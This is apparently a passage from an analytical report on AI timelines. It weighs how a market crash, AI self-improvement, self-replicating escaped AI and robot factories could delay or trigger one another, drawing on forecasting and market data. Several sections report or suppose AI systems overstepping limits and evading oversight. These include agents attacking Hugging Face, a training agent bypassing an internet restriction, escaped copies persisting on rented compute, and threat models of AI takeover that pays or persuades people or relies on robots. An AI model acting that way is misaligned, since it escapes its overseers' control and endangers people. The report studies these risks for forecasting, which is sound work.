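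Binder replies that the machinery is good enough and only the control is missing. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. AI trained on recordings of people controlling machines remotely can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder argues that if AI learned to do every job a person can do at a computer, it could operate such machines as well. This is good evidence that robots can do skilled work, but weaker evidence that they can do it cheaply for thousands of hours without breaking down, which a factory also needs.

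### Why this route probably comes after self-improvement

Physical work is more varied than AI research, and there is less data about it. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect AI to automate research first.

They also expect the physical loop to be slower at the start. A company can run millions of copies of a capable model at once after training it, but would need years to make millions of robots even with a perfect design. Building a factory also takes longer than training a model. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robots take perhaps one to four years.

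The order could be different for the first stage, in which AI directs human workers. This stage needs no better robots, and a company could introduce it while researchers were still doing much of the work in laboratories. It would raise output, but it wouldn't let factories build factories, because the number of human workers would still limit output.

Once started, the physical loop might last longer than the software one. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for physical industry than for software. Factories can grow by building more of the same machines, while software improves only if researchers keep finding new ideas, which may become too hard to find.

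The early effects would be those of an investment boom. Binder expects machinery and other physical goods to become more expensive at first, and more people to work in factories while the boom lasts. The larger disruption would come from the gap between countries that took part and those that didn't. If production doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival will have four times the rival's output, including weapons. Governments that no longer needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers might also have less reason to listen to them.

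### Whether an AI takeover needs robots

Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether a takeover requires it.

Those who think it is argue that an AI system's chips need electricity and cooling, and eventually break. If the system killed or disabled the people who run power stations, its own computers would soon stop. To survive, it would therefore have to wait until robots could maintain the power supply and, in the longer run, make new chips. Building those robots would take years and be hard to hide, so other countries would have time to attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also depended on people, since they ran on OpenAI's computers the whole time.

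The other side replies that an AI system could leave people alive and pay them. It might earn money by trading or running companies, and employees usually follow instructions without asking where a decision came from. Owners might hand over control voluntarily if AI managers made larger profits than human ones. The system could also get its robots openly, because companies would gladly buy data centres that robots maintain.

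Much of this disagreement is about what "takeover" means. An AI system could control a company or a government through people who cooperate, but to kill everyone and survive, it would need machines to do their work. It is harder to know whether people would stop cooperating once they understood what was happening. Workers can strike and governments can cut off electricity, but only if enough of them agree in time, and by then they might depend on the AI system for their income or their defence.

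People also disagree about how many robots would be enough. Some argue that a thousand could survive on what people left behind, using solar panels that last 25 to 30 years and building more robots from car parts. Ten doublings would turn a thousand into a million. Sceptics answer that robots made from scrap would be less reliable with each generation and that nobody could make modern chips this way. Companies avoid simpler methods of making chips because they are slow and expensive, which might matter less to a system with no competitors. Nobody has tested any of this. A takeover that relied on people who were paid or persuaded to help could come before robot factories, but one that did not use people would almost certainly have to wait until robots could at least keep the power on.

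## How one route delays or triggers another

Robot factories probably can't come before better AI, and the other routes also affect each other's timing. A crash could leave laboratories short of computers for research. Escaped AI systems could frighten investors into selling, and rapid self-improvement could cost people their jobs before governments had time to respond. Some of these links had small effects by the end of 2026, while others are still only plausible.

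### How much a crash would slow AI research

AI laboratories depend on investors for much of the money they spend on chips and researchers. If that funding stopped, laboratories would run fewer experiments and train smaller models, which would delay self-improvement. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter argued in an exchange with him that a crash would slow AI more than most technologies because AI progress is more sensitive to investment. By contrast, a lack of money did little to limit the iPhone, since Apple held over $250 billion in cash in 2017 without a good way to invest it.

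Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in computing investment would slow AI a lot, but he thought share prices could crash without one. The largest companies earn steady revenue even in bad years and could keep building. New computers from past investment would keep arriving, so a cut might take a couple of years to have much effect, and by then new advances could have attracted more money. He acknowledged that heavier borrowing had made the big companies' spending less secure. The reader was persuaded by the point about past investment and concluded that lower investment and weaker AI were unlikely to keep reinforcing each other.

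Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expects a crash to have at most modest effects on when AI becomes capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. This is plausible because a bankrupt data-centre company's chips still work, and a laboratory can rent them cheaply. Governments might also fund AI development if they feared falling behind a rival. But laboratories have relied on large yearly increases in computing power, which second-hand chips couldn't supply for long.

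The available estimates of the delay are rough. Todd thought that a 50 percent fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his forecast for transformative AI. One estimate in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* starts from an optimistic projection that models will use 200 to 400 times as much computing power by 2031, which a burst bubble might reduce by up to a factor of three. If the growth were steady over five years, a threefold shortfall would mean a delay of about one year.

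### A two-year freeze in computing power

A freeze in computing power could delay AI by less time than the freeze lasts, because software would keep improving. As a simplified example, suppose computing power and software efficiency each triple every year. Effective computing power, the product of the two, then grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold in two years. If computing power stops growing for two years while software improves as before, effective computing power grows only ninefold in that time. It reaches 81 times its starting level one year after the freeze ends, so the two-year freeze causes a one-year delay.

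In general, if a freeze lasts *F* years, and *h* and *s* are the yearly growth factors of computing power and software, the delay is

*F* × log *h* / (log *h* + log *s*)

This formula assumes that the freeze doesn't affect software. The table adds a case in which it does, and another in which AI has already sped up software progress.

| Software progress | Two years' growth without a freeze | Two years' growth with a freeze | Delay |
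|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 81-fold | 9-fold | 12 months |
| Normally triples every year, but only triples once during the freeze | 81-fold | 3-fold | 18 months |
| Grows ninefold every year because of AI | 729-fold | 81-fold | 8 months |

A delay of 18 months may be more realistic than one of 12, because researchers need computers to test new methods. The eight-month delay requires AI researchers to keep finding improvements without extra experiments, and it is uncertain whether they could.

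Computing power would keep growing if spending on chips stayed flat, and stopping that growth would take a much deeper cut in spending. A company that buys a million chips every year has three million after three years and four million after four, if none wear out. Its computing power grows by a third in the fourth year with no rise in spending.

If a crash made companies cut spending in early 2027 and the cuts took two years to affect AI laboratories, the laboratories would not notice much until 2029. Jack Clark gives a better than 60 percent chance that an AI system will train its own successor before then. If he is right, a crash in 2027 would probably be too late to prevent it.

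The same crash would delay robot factories more than software research, because every extra factory needs new money, while the research can continue on existing computers.

### What companies did in November and December 2026

The market fall of November 2026 partly tested these arguments. At the worst point, Nvidia's shares had lost nearly half their value, about the drop Todd had considered, but investment forecasts stayed very high.

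At the end of October, five large technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). On November 30, the credit-rating agency Moody's forecast that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave would together invest over $1 trillion in 2027, up from about $800 billion in 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). JPMorgan expected all AI-related investment to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off.

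Moody's saw little risk of spending cuts in 2027, partly because the companies had already committed much of the money, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026). Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that buyers had reserved almost all of the 2027 and 2028 supply of memory for AI systems. These commitments are good evidence for Todd's argument that past decisions keep computing power growing for a while.

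The six companies could also pay for most of the construction themselves. They generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June. If outside money disappeared and this cash flow stayed the same, they could still invest about four fifths as much as in 2026. But the cash flow might fall too, because some of their customers are AI companies that pay with investors' money.

Fund managers were less confident than Moody's. In a November Bank of America survey, 52 percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Both could be right, since one company could cut spending while the total rose. Moody's also warned that raising money might be getting harder for the companies, and that spending in 2028 and 2029 would depend on how much AI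 developers earned from end customers.

According to Securities Times' *逐步终止！美国科技巨头，大动作* (2026), Microsoft gave up a preliminary agreement for 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia and an expansion in Texas worth tens of billions of dollars. It also cancelled a deal of about $3 billion at Loughton in England, where grid connection delays meant power was not expected until the 2030s. The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* adds that Microsoft was switching off older chips it rented from Oracle. News of these decisions had appeared by November 8, before the worst of the market fall, so high costs, delays and outdated chips explain them better than the fall does.

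Other companies kept expanding. OpenAI signed a six-year deal for 457 megawatts of computing power, which the supplier is to install in full by early 2028, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. Oracle raised $20 billion in early November, half of it as debt at 7 to 8.5 percent interest, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*. Oracle said it had all the money it needed to build for OpenAI. On December 1, The Business Times reported that Amazon was seeking another $13 billion and that a developer of frontier models had agreed to a $7.2 billion lease with Hut 8.

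CoreWeave had fewer options. It said it would borrow against its customers' contracts rather than sell ordinary bonds at current prices, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). So lenders were still willing to finance data centres, but they wanted more security from weaker companies.

Local opposition probably stopped more projects than the market fall did. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition ended 16 US projects, worth an estimated $64 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier. On November 3, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. Goldman Sachs expected only about 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on schedule, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot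 datacenter växer*.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027 after the elections, though its finance chief said the expansion would continue. If a shortage of computers slows AI in 2027, the cause may be a lack of permits and electricity more than a lack of money.

### Whether a crash would make escape more likely

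A crash could reduce the risk of escape by delaying more capable models. Laboratories would also do fewer large training runs and tests, which have given agents most of their opportunities to escape. But a crash would not remove the open-weight models people have already downloaded.

A financial crash could even help copies of those models survive. If demand for computing power collapsed, renting machines would become cheaper, so an agent with a fixed income could run more copies. Struggling cloud companies might lay off security staff and take longer to find the copies. In the population model, copies would gain hosts faster and lose them more slowly.

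Laboratories that were short of money might also spend less on safety or release models sooner. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns made it a bad time to go public and that the company felt no pressure to do so, according to Investing News Network. A company about to run out of cash would find it harder to wait. The November fall did not show how laboratories behave when short of money, because the leading ones could still raise it. Anthropic completed the largest stock-market listing on record during the fall.

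Independent safety research could lose money too. Todd pointed out that many of its donors own stakes in AI companies, so a crash could halve their wealth. He also expected that people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had believed in a bubble, and that this would make new laws harder to pass for some years. Lost funding and public criticism could damage morale and cause disputes within the movement. Slower AI progress would offset some of this.

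Some campaigners instead see a crash as an excellent opportunity for regulation, because AI companies would lose political influence and artists, workers and environmentalists could unite behind limits on computing power or the use of personal data. But they also expect laws aimed at superhuman AI to become harder to pass, because the public would doubt that such AI was possible. A crash might therefore make it easier to pass laws on product liability but harder to pass laws against loss of control, which matter more for preventing AI systems from escaping.

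Candidates who wanted stricter rules won on November 3, 2026, and their victories helped cause the market fall that followed. The events of that year therefore can't settle the question.

### How warnings about AI move share prices

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published a call to slow AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Technology shares fell on Monday, September 14, the next trading day. Investing News Network described a worldwide sell-off in AI and chip shares.

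Investors had a plausible reason to react, since slower development could mean fewer orders for chips. They also moved money from chipmakers into software and large technology companies, which fits this explanation better than a general panic. But they had other worries at the same time. According to ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026), interest rates had risen, and critics in Congress had suggested measures such as a "kill switch" for AI systems.

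The effect of one piece of news on a single day's share prices is hard to measure. Suppose chip shares fall 4 percent while the whole market falls 1 percent, and chip shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. The market's fall explains 1.5 percentage points of the drop. The other 2.5 points come from all the chip news that day and from chance, so the warning may have caused only part of them. The same problem applies to September 14.

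Chip shares recovered within about a week, as a new AI assistant from Meta became a hit. Investors may have decided that the warning would change little, or the warning may have had a lasting effect that good news hid. On September 18, the S&P 500 was still up 11 percent for the year.

A binding agreement to slow down would probably have a larger effect than a warning, because companies would buy fewer chips. AI investment accounted for about a third of US economic growth in 2026, according to research by the bank ING cited by ABC News. An attempt to prevent loss of control could therefore help cause a recession, although a gradual slowdown would give companies time to adjust.

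### The training pauses of 2026

Incidents can delay self-improvement when laboratories stop work to repair their safeguards. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and affected models that OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped external cybersecurity tests.

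OpenAI began a broader pause in September. On September 20, an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by September 25 it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It is unclear whether the pause had ended by early December. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

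The August pauses probably delayed self-improvement by a few weeks at most. If software takes a year to double, a complete stop for two weeks would leave it only about 3 percent behind, and neither company stopped completely. METR still found a large acceleration at Anthropic in its November estimate. OpenAI's September pause could matter more because it had no fixed end. However, a pause at one company may mostly help its competitors, while a long pause at all the leading laboratories would delay the whole route.

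### How self-improvement could bring on the other routes

Faster AI progress could bring on a crash sooner, even though investors are paying for that progress. Investing News Network gives several examples from 2026. Software shares fell after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, because investors feared that agents would replace software products. Shares in memory-chip makers fell after Google published TurboQuant, a method for running models with far less memory. AI shares fell in July when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheaper model. AI that did its own research would probably produce such surprises more often.

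Greater efficiency reduces demand for chips only if use grows by less than the efficiency gain. If a model needs a third as much computing power per use and people use it three times as much, demand stays the same. If they use it only twice as much, demand falls by a third.

Rapid improvement would also make the displacement spiral more likely, because workers would have less time to retrain and governments less time to respond. The job figures for 2026 give little support for this so far. But laboratories might use many of their chips for research, leaving fewer for office work and slowing the job losses.

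There is better evidence that more capable AI brings self-replication closer. In Palisade's tests, newer Claude models were much better at installing a working model on another computer. More efficient software would also let capable models run on smaller machines, so copies could run in more places. Defenders could use better AI to find and repair flaws faster, but they would have to repair millions of machines, and a copy could still install itself on any they missed.

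AI could help build robot factories by designing cheaper robots and training them in simulation, though engineers would still have to test the robots with real parts. Self-improvement might delay the factories at first, because data centres compete with them for chips, electricity and construction workers.

The evidence is strongest for links that had visible effects in 2026 or that researchers could test directly.

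| Cause | Route affected | Likely effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Self-improvement | Delays it, perhaps by one or two years | Moderate that a deep cut in investment would cause a delay; weak on its length |
| Crash | Robot factories | Delays them | Weak; no direct observations |
| Crash | Self-replication | Could delay it or bring it closer | Weak; plausible arguments on both sides |
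| Incidents and warnings | Crash | Bring it closer | Weak; one brief fall with several possible causes |
| Incidents | Self-improvement | Delay it, by weeks in August 2026 | Strong that the pauses happened; weak on how much progress they cost |
| Self-improvement | Crash | Brings it closer | Moderate for falls in particular groups of shares; weak for job losses |
| Self-improvement | Self-replication | Brings it closer | Strong for the ability to copy; weak for survival outside a test |
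| Self-improvement | Robot factories | Brings them closer, possibly after an initial delay | Weak; mostly theoretical |

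## Why the timing is hard to predict

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how the routes affect each other would struggle to put dates on them. A crash can be likely for years before it happens, and an AI system that is able to escape may never do so. People also respond to forecasts, sometimes enough to make the forecasts wrong.

### Fragile markets and the events that break them

In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The Nasdaq Composite was then at about 1,300. It peaked at about 5,049 in March 2000, more than three years later, and fell to 1,114 by October 2002. Greenspan had reason to worry, but an investor who sold on the day of the speech missed a nearly fourfold rise, and the low was only about 14 percent below the selling price.

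Such long delays may occur because a crash needs both a fragile market and a trigger. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) argues that the fragility is the real cause and the trigger is secondary. *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000* applies the same idea to the crash of 1998, which followed bad news from Russia, and claims that other news would have set it off within about a month. This claim is hard to test because people can find some news to blame after any crash.

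Even someone who knew exactly how fragile a market was could not predict when it would crash. Suppose a market is so fragile that each month has a 10 percent chance of bringing news bad enough to crash it. The crash is then about as likely as not to come within seven months, but it has a 10 percent chance of coming in the first month and about the same chance of taking more than 22 months.

Some physicists claim they can do much better. *Predictability of catastrophic events* reports that patterns in share prices pointed to the crashes of 1929 and 1987 years in advance. The method looks for prices that rise faster and faster while swinging up and down at shorter and shorter intervals. The usual formula is

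ln *p* = *A* + *B*(*t*<sub>c</sub> − *t*)^*m* + *C*(*t*<sub>c</sub> − *t*)^*m* × cos(*ω* ln(*t*<sub>c</sub> − *t*) − *φ*)

where *p* is the price at time *t* and *t*<sub>c</sub> is the most likely time of the crash. A computer searches for the values of all seven unknowns, including *t*<sub>c</sub>, that best fit past prices. The weakness is that seven adjustable numbers can fit many price histories, including those of booms that faded without a crash. The researchers also knew about 1929 and 1987 when they developed the method. Published predictions with dates, failures included, would be a much better test.

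Longer market records give little support for predicting exactly when a crash will come. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) counts a boom as a bubble only if a crash wipes out the earlier gains, and finds that bubbles are extremely rare. Booms did not reliably predict crashes, though they did predict larger price movements in both directions. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* compared share valuations with later returns and found a clear relationship over ten years but no correlation over one.

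Debt is a more useful warning sign. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a 2020 study of financial crises since the Second World War. When credit and asset prices both grew rapidly in the same sector, the chance of a crisis starting within three years was about 40 percent. Spread evenly, that is about 16 percent a year, which is high enough to justify preparations but far too low to predict which year a crisis will start.

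### The record of bubble warnings

People often recognise a bubble while it is growing. Lamont's *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* lists New York Times headlines about a "speculative mania" in April 1929, months before the peak, and about economists who rejected talk of a bubble in January 1999, 14 months before the peak. Others think widespread worry is reassuring. The Irish Times' *Could all the AI bubble warnings actually be a positive?* (2025) reports a study that found markets tend not to be in a bubble when people are worried about one.

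Economists Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of London Business School and Cambridge tested press warnings on a much larger scale in *Crying Wolf* (2026). They used language models to read 795,964 articles from The Economist, about 468,000 of which discussed financial markets in some depth, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The articles implied an average 20 percent chance of a major collapse within six months, but collapses followed in about 5.7 percent of cases.

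So the press mainly got the timing wrong. If each half-year has an independent 5.7 percent chance of a collapse, the chance over two years is about 21 percent. A reader who took "within six months" to mean "within two years" would have had roughly the right probability.

Warnings were more informative when they became unusually frequent. Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026) explains how the economists turned them into an index, using 22 bubbles in ten countries. The index was higher in a random bubble month than in an ordinary month 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the dot-com bubble, the figure was 94 percent. A rising index also tended to precede one or two years of weak returns on the Nasdaq.

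For September 2026, the economists' preferred model put the chance that AI shares were in a bubble at 97 percent, the figure many headlines reported, but two alternative models put it at only about 40 percent. The articles used to build the index end in 2013, so its reading for 2026 depends on past bubbles resembling this one. The economists also acknowledge that the language models' training data included information about historical crashes, which may have influenced how the models scored old articles.

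They also warn that identifying a bubble does not reveal when it will end, because warnings often come months or years before the peak. London Business School's own article, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), was less careful. It appeared on November 25, the day the Nasdaq-100 briefly fell into bear-market territory. By December 1 the index had closed nearly 6 percent higher. A week's rise does not refute the study, but it shows that the study is little help in choosing a day to sell.

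Warnings about AI shares have come over more than a year. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* dates two of the reports to October 2025, and the June warning is from Lichtenberg's *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm* (2026).

| Date | Judgement | Distance from the Nasdaq-100's peak on October 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The Bank of England warns of a fall; Goldman Sachs says on the same day that there is no bubble yet | About 12 months before |
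| November 2025 | More than half of fund managers in a Bank of America survey see AI shares in a bubble | About 11 months before |
| June 12, 2026 | An economist who had denied there was a bubble raises the alarm | Nearly 4 months before |
| November 23, 2026 | Paul Krugman writes that the bubble is bursting | 7 weeks after |

Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, says he is less confident about an AI bubble than he was about the US housing bubble in August 2005, because AI is such a new technology. His housing warning came three years before the worst point of the financial crisis that followed.

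Prominent economists can also fail to foresee a market crash. Fourteen days before the crash of October 29, 1929, Irving Fisher of Yale said he expected share prices to go much higher, according to *Critical Market Crashes*. e15's *Ekonomové neumí předpovídat krize* cites a study of 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, which found that forecasters missed more than 80 percent of recessions even in the year they struck. The severity table counts an event as serious only if it includes both a bear market and a recession, so a forecaster would have to get two difficult predictions right.

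### How METR measures progress

Forecasts of AI capability have an advantage over forecasts of crashes, because researchers can measure a fairly steady trend. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a set of mostly software tasks takes skilled people, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task much faster than a person would.

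METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 0.8 (an illustrative value) and the horizon is 16 hours, the model reaches an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of less than three hours. Someone who needs reliable work should therefore expect to wait longer than the 50 percent figure suggests.

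METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from AISI and Anthropic are between those two figures, at about four months.

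### What a small difference in growth does to a date

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from 16-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven.

| Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 10 months | About 20 months |
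| 4 months | About 14 months | About 28 months |
| 196 days | About 22 months | About 45 months |

Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, month-long tasks would arrive in January 2027 on the fastest of these trends and January 2028 on the slowest. For year-long tasks, the gap grows from one year to two. Two years after the test, the horizon would be about 4,700 hours on the fastest trend and about 210 hours on the slowest.

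An error in today's horizon matters much less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A cut of that size is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fast rate and two at the slow one. So the biggest question is how long the recent speed will last. The period since 2024 is more relevant if companies have made a lasting change in how they train AI, but the longer record is safer if the recent speed depended on spending increases that cannot continue.

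More measurements would normally settle this, but METR is running out of suitable tasks. It calls time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* would take a person more than eight hours, and the best models now complete many of them. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model. Without them, the estimate depends heavily on a few successes or failures and on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success rate.

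METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The ends of that interval are four doublings apart, which is nearly a year of progress even at the fast rate. METR also said its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

Longer tasks are expensive to create. If a skilled person costs $100 an hour, having three people complete each of ten month-long tasks would cost METR about $500,000 for the working time alone. METR would also need to find people willing to spend a month on a test, and the models would continue to improve in the meantime.

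Even if we could predict exactly when AI will reach a 167-hour horizon, we could not predict exactly when it will be able to improve itself without human researchers, because long programming tasks with clear goals do not test research judgement.

### An able AI system does not escape on a schedule

To escape, an agent needs more than the ability to copy itself. It must have a reason to leave, or make an error that takes it outside its limits. It must also find an opening, and people must fail to notice in time to stop it. The chance of each of these can change even if the agent's abilities stay the same.

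Suppose a company gives agents 1,000 tasks a month that could lead to an escape. In one task in 100 an agent tries to install a copy elsewhere, one attempt in 50 finds an opening, and staff fail to notice one in ten of those. The expected number of escapes is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02 a month

which means an average wait of 50 months. If all three probabilities were twice as high, the wait would be about six months. If all three were half as high, it would be 33 years. These numbers are invented, but nobody knows the real ones to within a factor of two.

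Multiplying the probabilities also assumes they are independent. A company that secures its sandbox poorly may well monitor poorly too, which would make escapes more frequent than calculated. OpenAI's agents found both weaknesses in 2026. The date could also depend on one person's decision, because a criminal could tell an open-weight model to spread.

AI could cause a financial crash by disappointing investors or by replacing too many workers, so its capabilities alone do not determine when a crash would happen. Better forecasts of AI progress would not necessarily improve forecasts of share prices. An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) also considers the path of AI adoption particularly hard to predict.

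### How AI forecasts have fared

Experts have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, asked AI experts and superforecasters when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

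The institute's newer panel may be making the same mistake. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so progress on tests could be much faster than expected without AGI arriving correspondingly sooner.

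*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI progress month by month and has AI surpass the best human programmers in March 2027. In early 2026 the same group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. If all progress continued at that pace, the 23 months from publication to the programming milestone would become about 35, moving it to March 2028. The group graded its own work, though it had little reason to choose such an unflattering number. One slow year is also weak evidence about 2026, when METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

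Forecasters have since revised their dates in opposite directions. At the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, put the first general AI system in 2031. By July 2026, the median had moved to October 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project had moved their dates for automated coding later during 2025, but in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) they moved them earlier by more than a year. One of their reasons was that time horizons were doubling faster, every 4 to 4.5 months.

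A forecast date can move later even when AI progress meets expectations. If an event has a constant 11 percent chance of happening each year, the median wait is always about six years. Each year without the event therefore makes the median date one year later, even if nobody learns anything new. The Metaculus date has behaved roughly like this, staying a little over six years away, so its move isn't strong evidence that AI has slowed down.

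Definitions explain some of the remaining disagreement. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general AI", an easier standard. Its median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028, four years before the date for the harder standard. Expert forecasts also call for caution because confident experts have generally predicted poorly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 28,000 predictions from almost 300 experts over 20 years. The average expert did no better than chance, according to e15. Experts who drew on many sources and kept revising their estimates did better than those who relied on one big theory.

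### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of a financial crash can cause the crash, whereas an earthquake forecast has no effect on the earthquake. *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000* describes the resulting dilemma. If nobody believes a correct warning, the market crashes anyway. If everybody believes it, their panic causes the crash. If only some investors believed it and sold gradually, prices might fall gently, and the forecaster would appear to have been wrong.

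The effect of a public warning also depends on its timing. *The Boy Who Cried Bubble* (2014) models investors who stay in a bubble hoping to sell before it bursts. In the model, a premature warning can shorten the bubble, but a late one can prolong it. A central bank that waits to warn until it is sure there is a bubble could therefore make it last longer, though real investors may not behave like those in the model.

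It is hard to prove that a warning moved a real market. *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (The Irish Times, 2026) notes that software shares had already fallen a lot before Citrini's essay. Rajna Gibson and colleagues found that news about irrational markets may affect share returns. An article from CAIA, an association for investment professionals, dismisses that claim, arguing that reporters don't cause a problem by describing it. This objection is fair when prices and news coverage both respond to the same events, but weaker when investors sell because they expect other readers to sell.

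Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller point out in *Crash Narratives* (2022) that crashes are too rare for people to judge the odds from experience, so they rely partly on press accounts of earlier ones. Comparisons with 2000 could therefore make investors sell sooner than they did then, which would make the pattern of that crash a less useful guide.

A warning about AI can also prevent what it predicts. Dario Amodei warned of a persistent botnet by September 2027. If laboratories respond by pausing risky training and repairing their sandboxes, and the botnet never appears, it will be hard to tell whether he was wrong or people listened. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 may instead speed up development, because the company can direct chips and staff towards meeting that date, and competitors who believe the target may hurry too.

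### What forecasters have to work with on each route

A base rate is how often something has happened in the past. It is most useful for events that recur under similar conditions, while a trend is more useful for something that has never happened but seems to be approaching.

| Route | Base rate | Measured trend | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Yes, from two centuries of share prices and many financial crises | Debt and valuations, but neither gives a date | What will trigger it, and when |
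| Self-improvement | None | Task length and the pace of progress | Whether faster research keeps accelerating |
| Self-replication | None for unauthorised copies at large | Success at copying in tests | How often agents will try, and how long copies will survive |
| Robot factories | None for factories that build factories | Number of robots | When robots can replace most human workers |

The base rate for crashes is less precise than it looks. The 5.7 percent in *Crying Wolf* is the rate of major market collapses, not of bear markets combined with recessions, and it averages over very different periods. Because AI borrowing was so high in late 2026, the true chance could be well above that average. Forecasters can still start from the base rate and adjust it.

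Self-improvement has the best trends, but they measure progress towards a threshold whose position is unknown. For robot factories, the available trend mostly covers robot arms that repeat fixed movements. A self-sustaining population of escaped AI systems is the hardest event to predict. It has never happened, and tests of copying do not measure how quickly defenders around the world would remove the copies.

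## Estimating which route comes first

Forecasters can estimate the order of the routes without predicting when any of them will happen. They need to know how likely each route is to happen in a given year compared with the others, and how fast those relative odds are changing. They can then estimate the order with the competing-risks method, which is usually applied to causes of death. Unlike a death, though, a crash doesn't rule out the other routes.

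### How the calculation works

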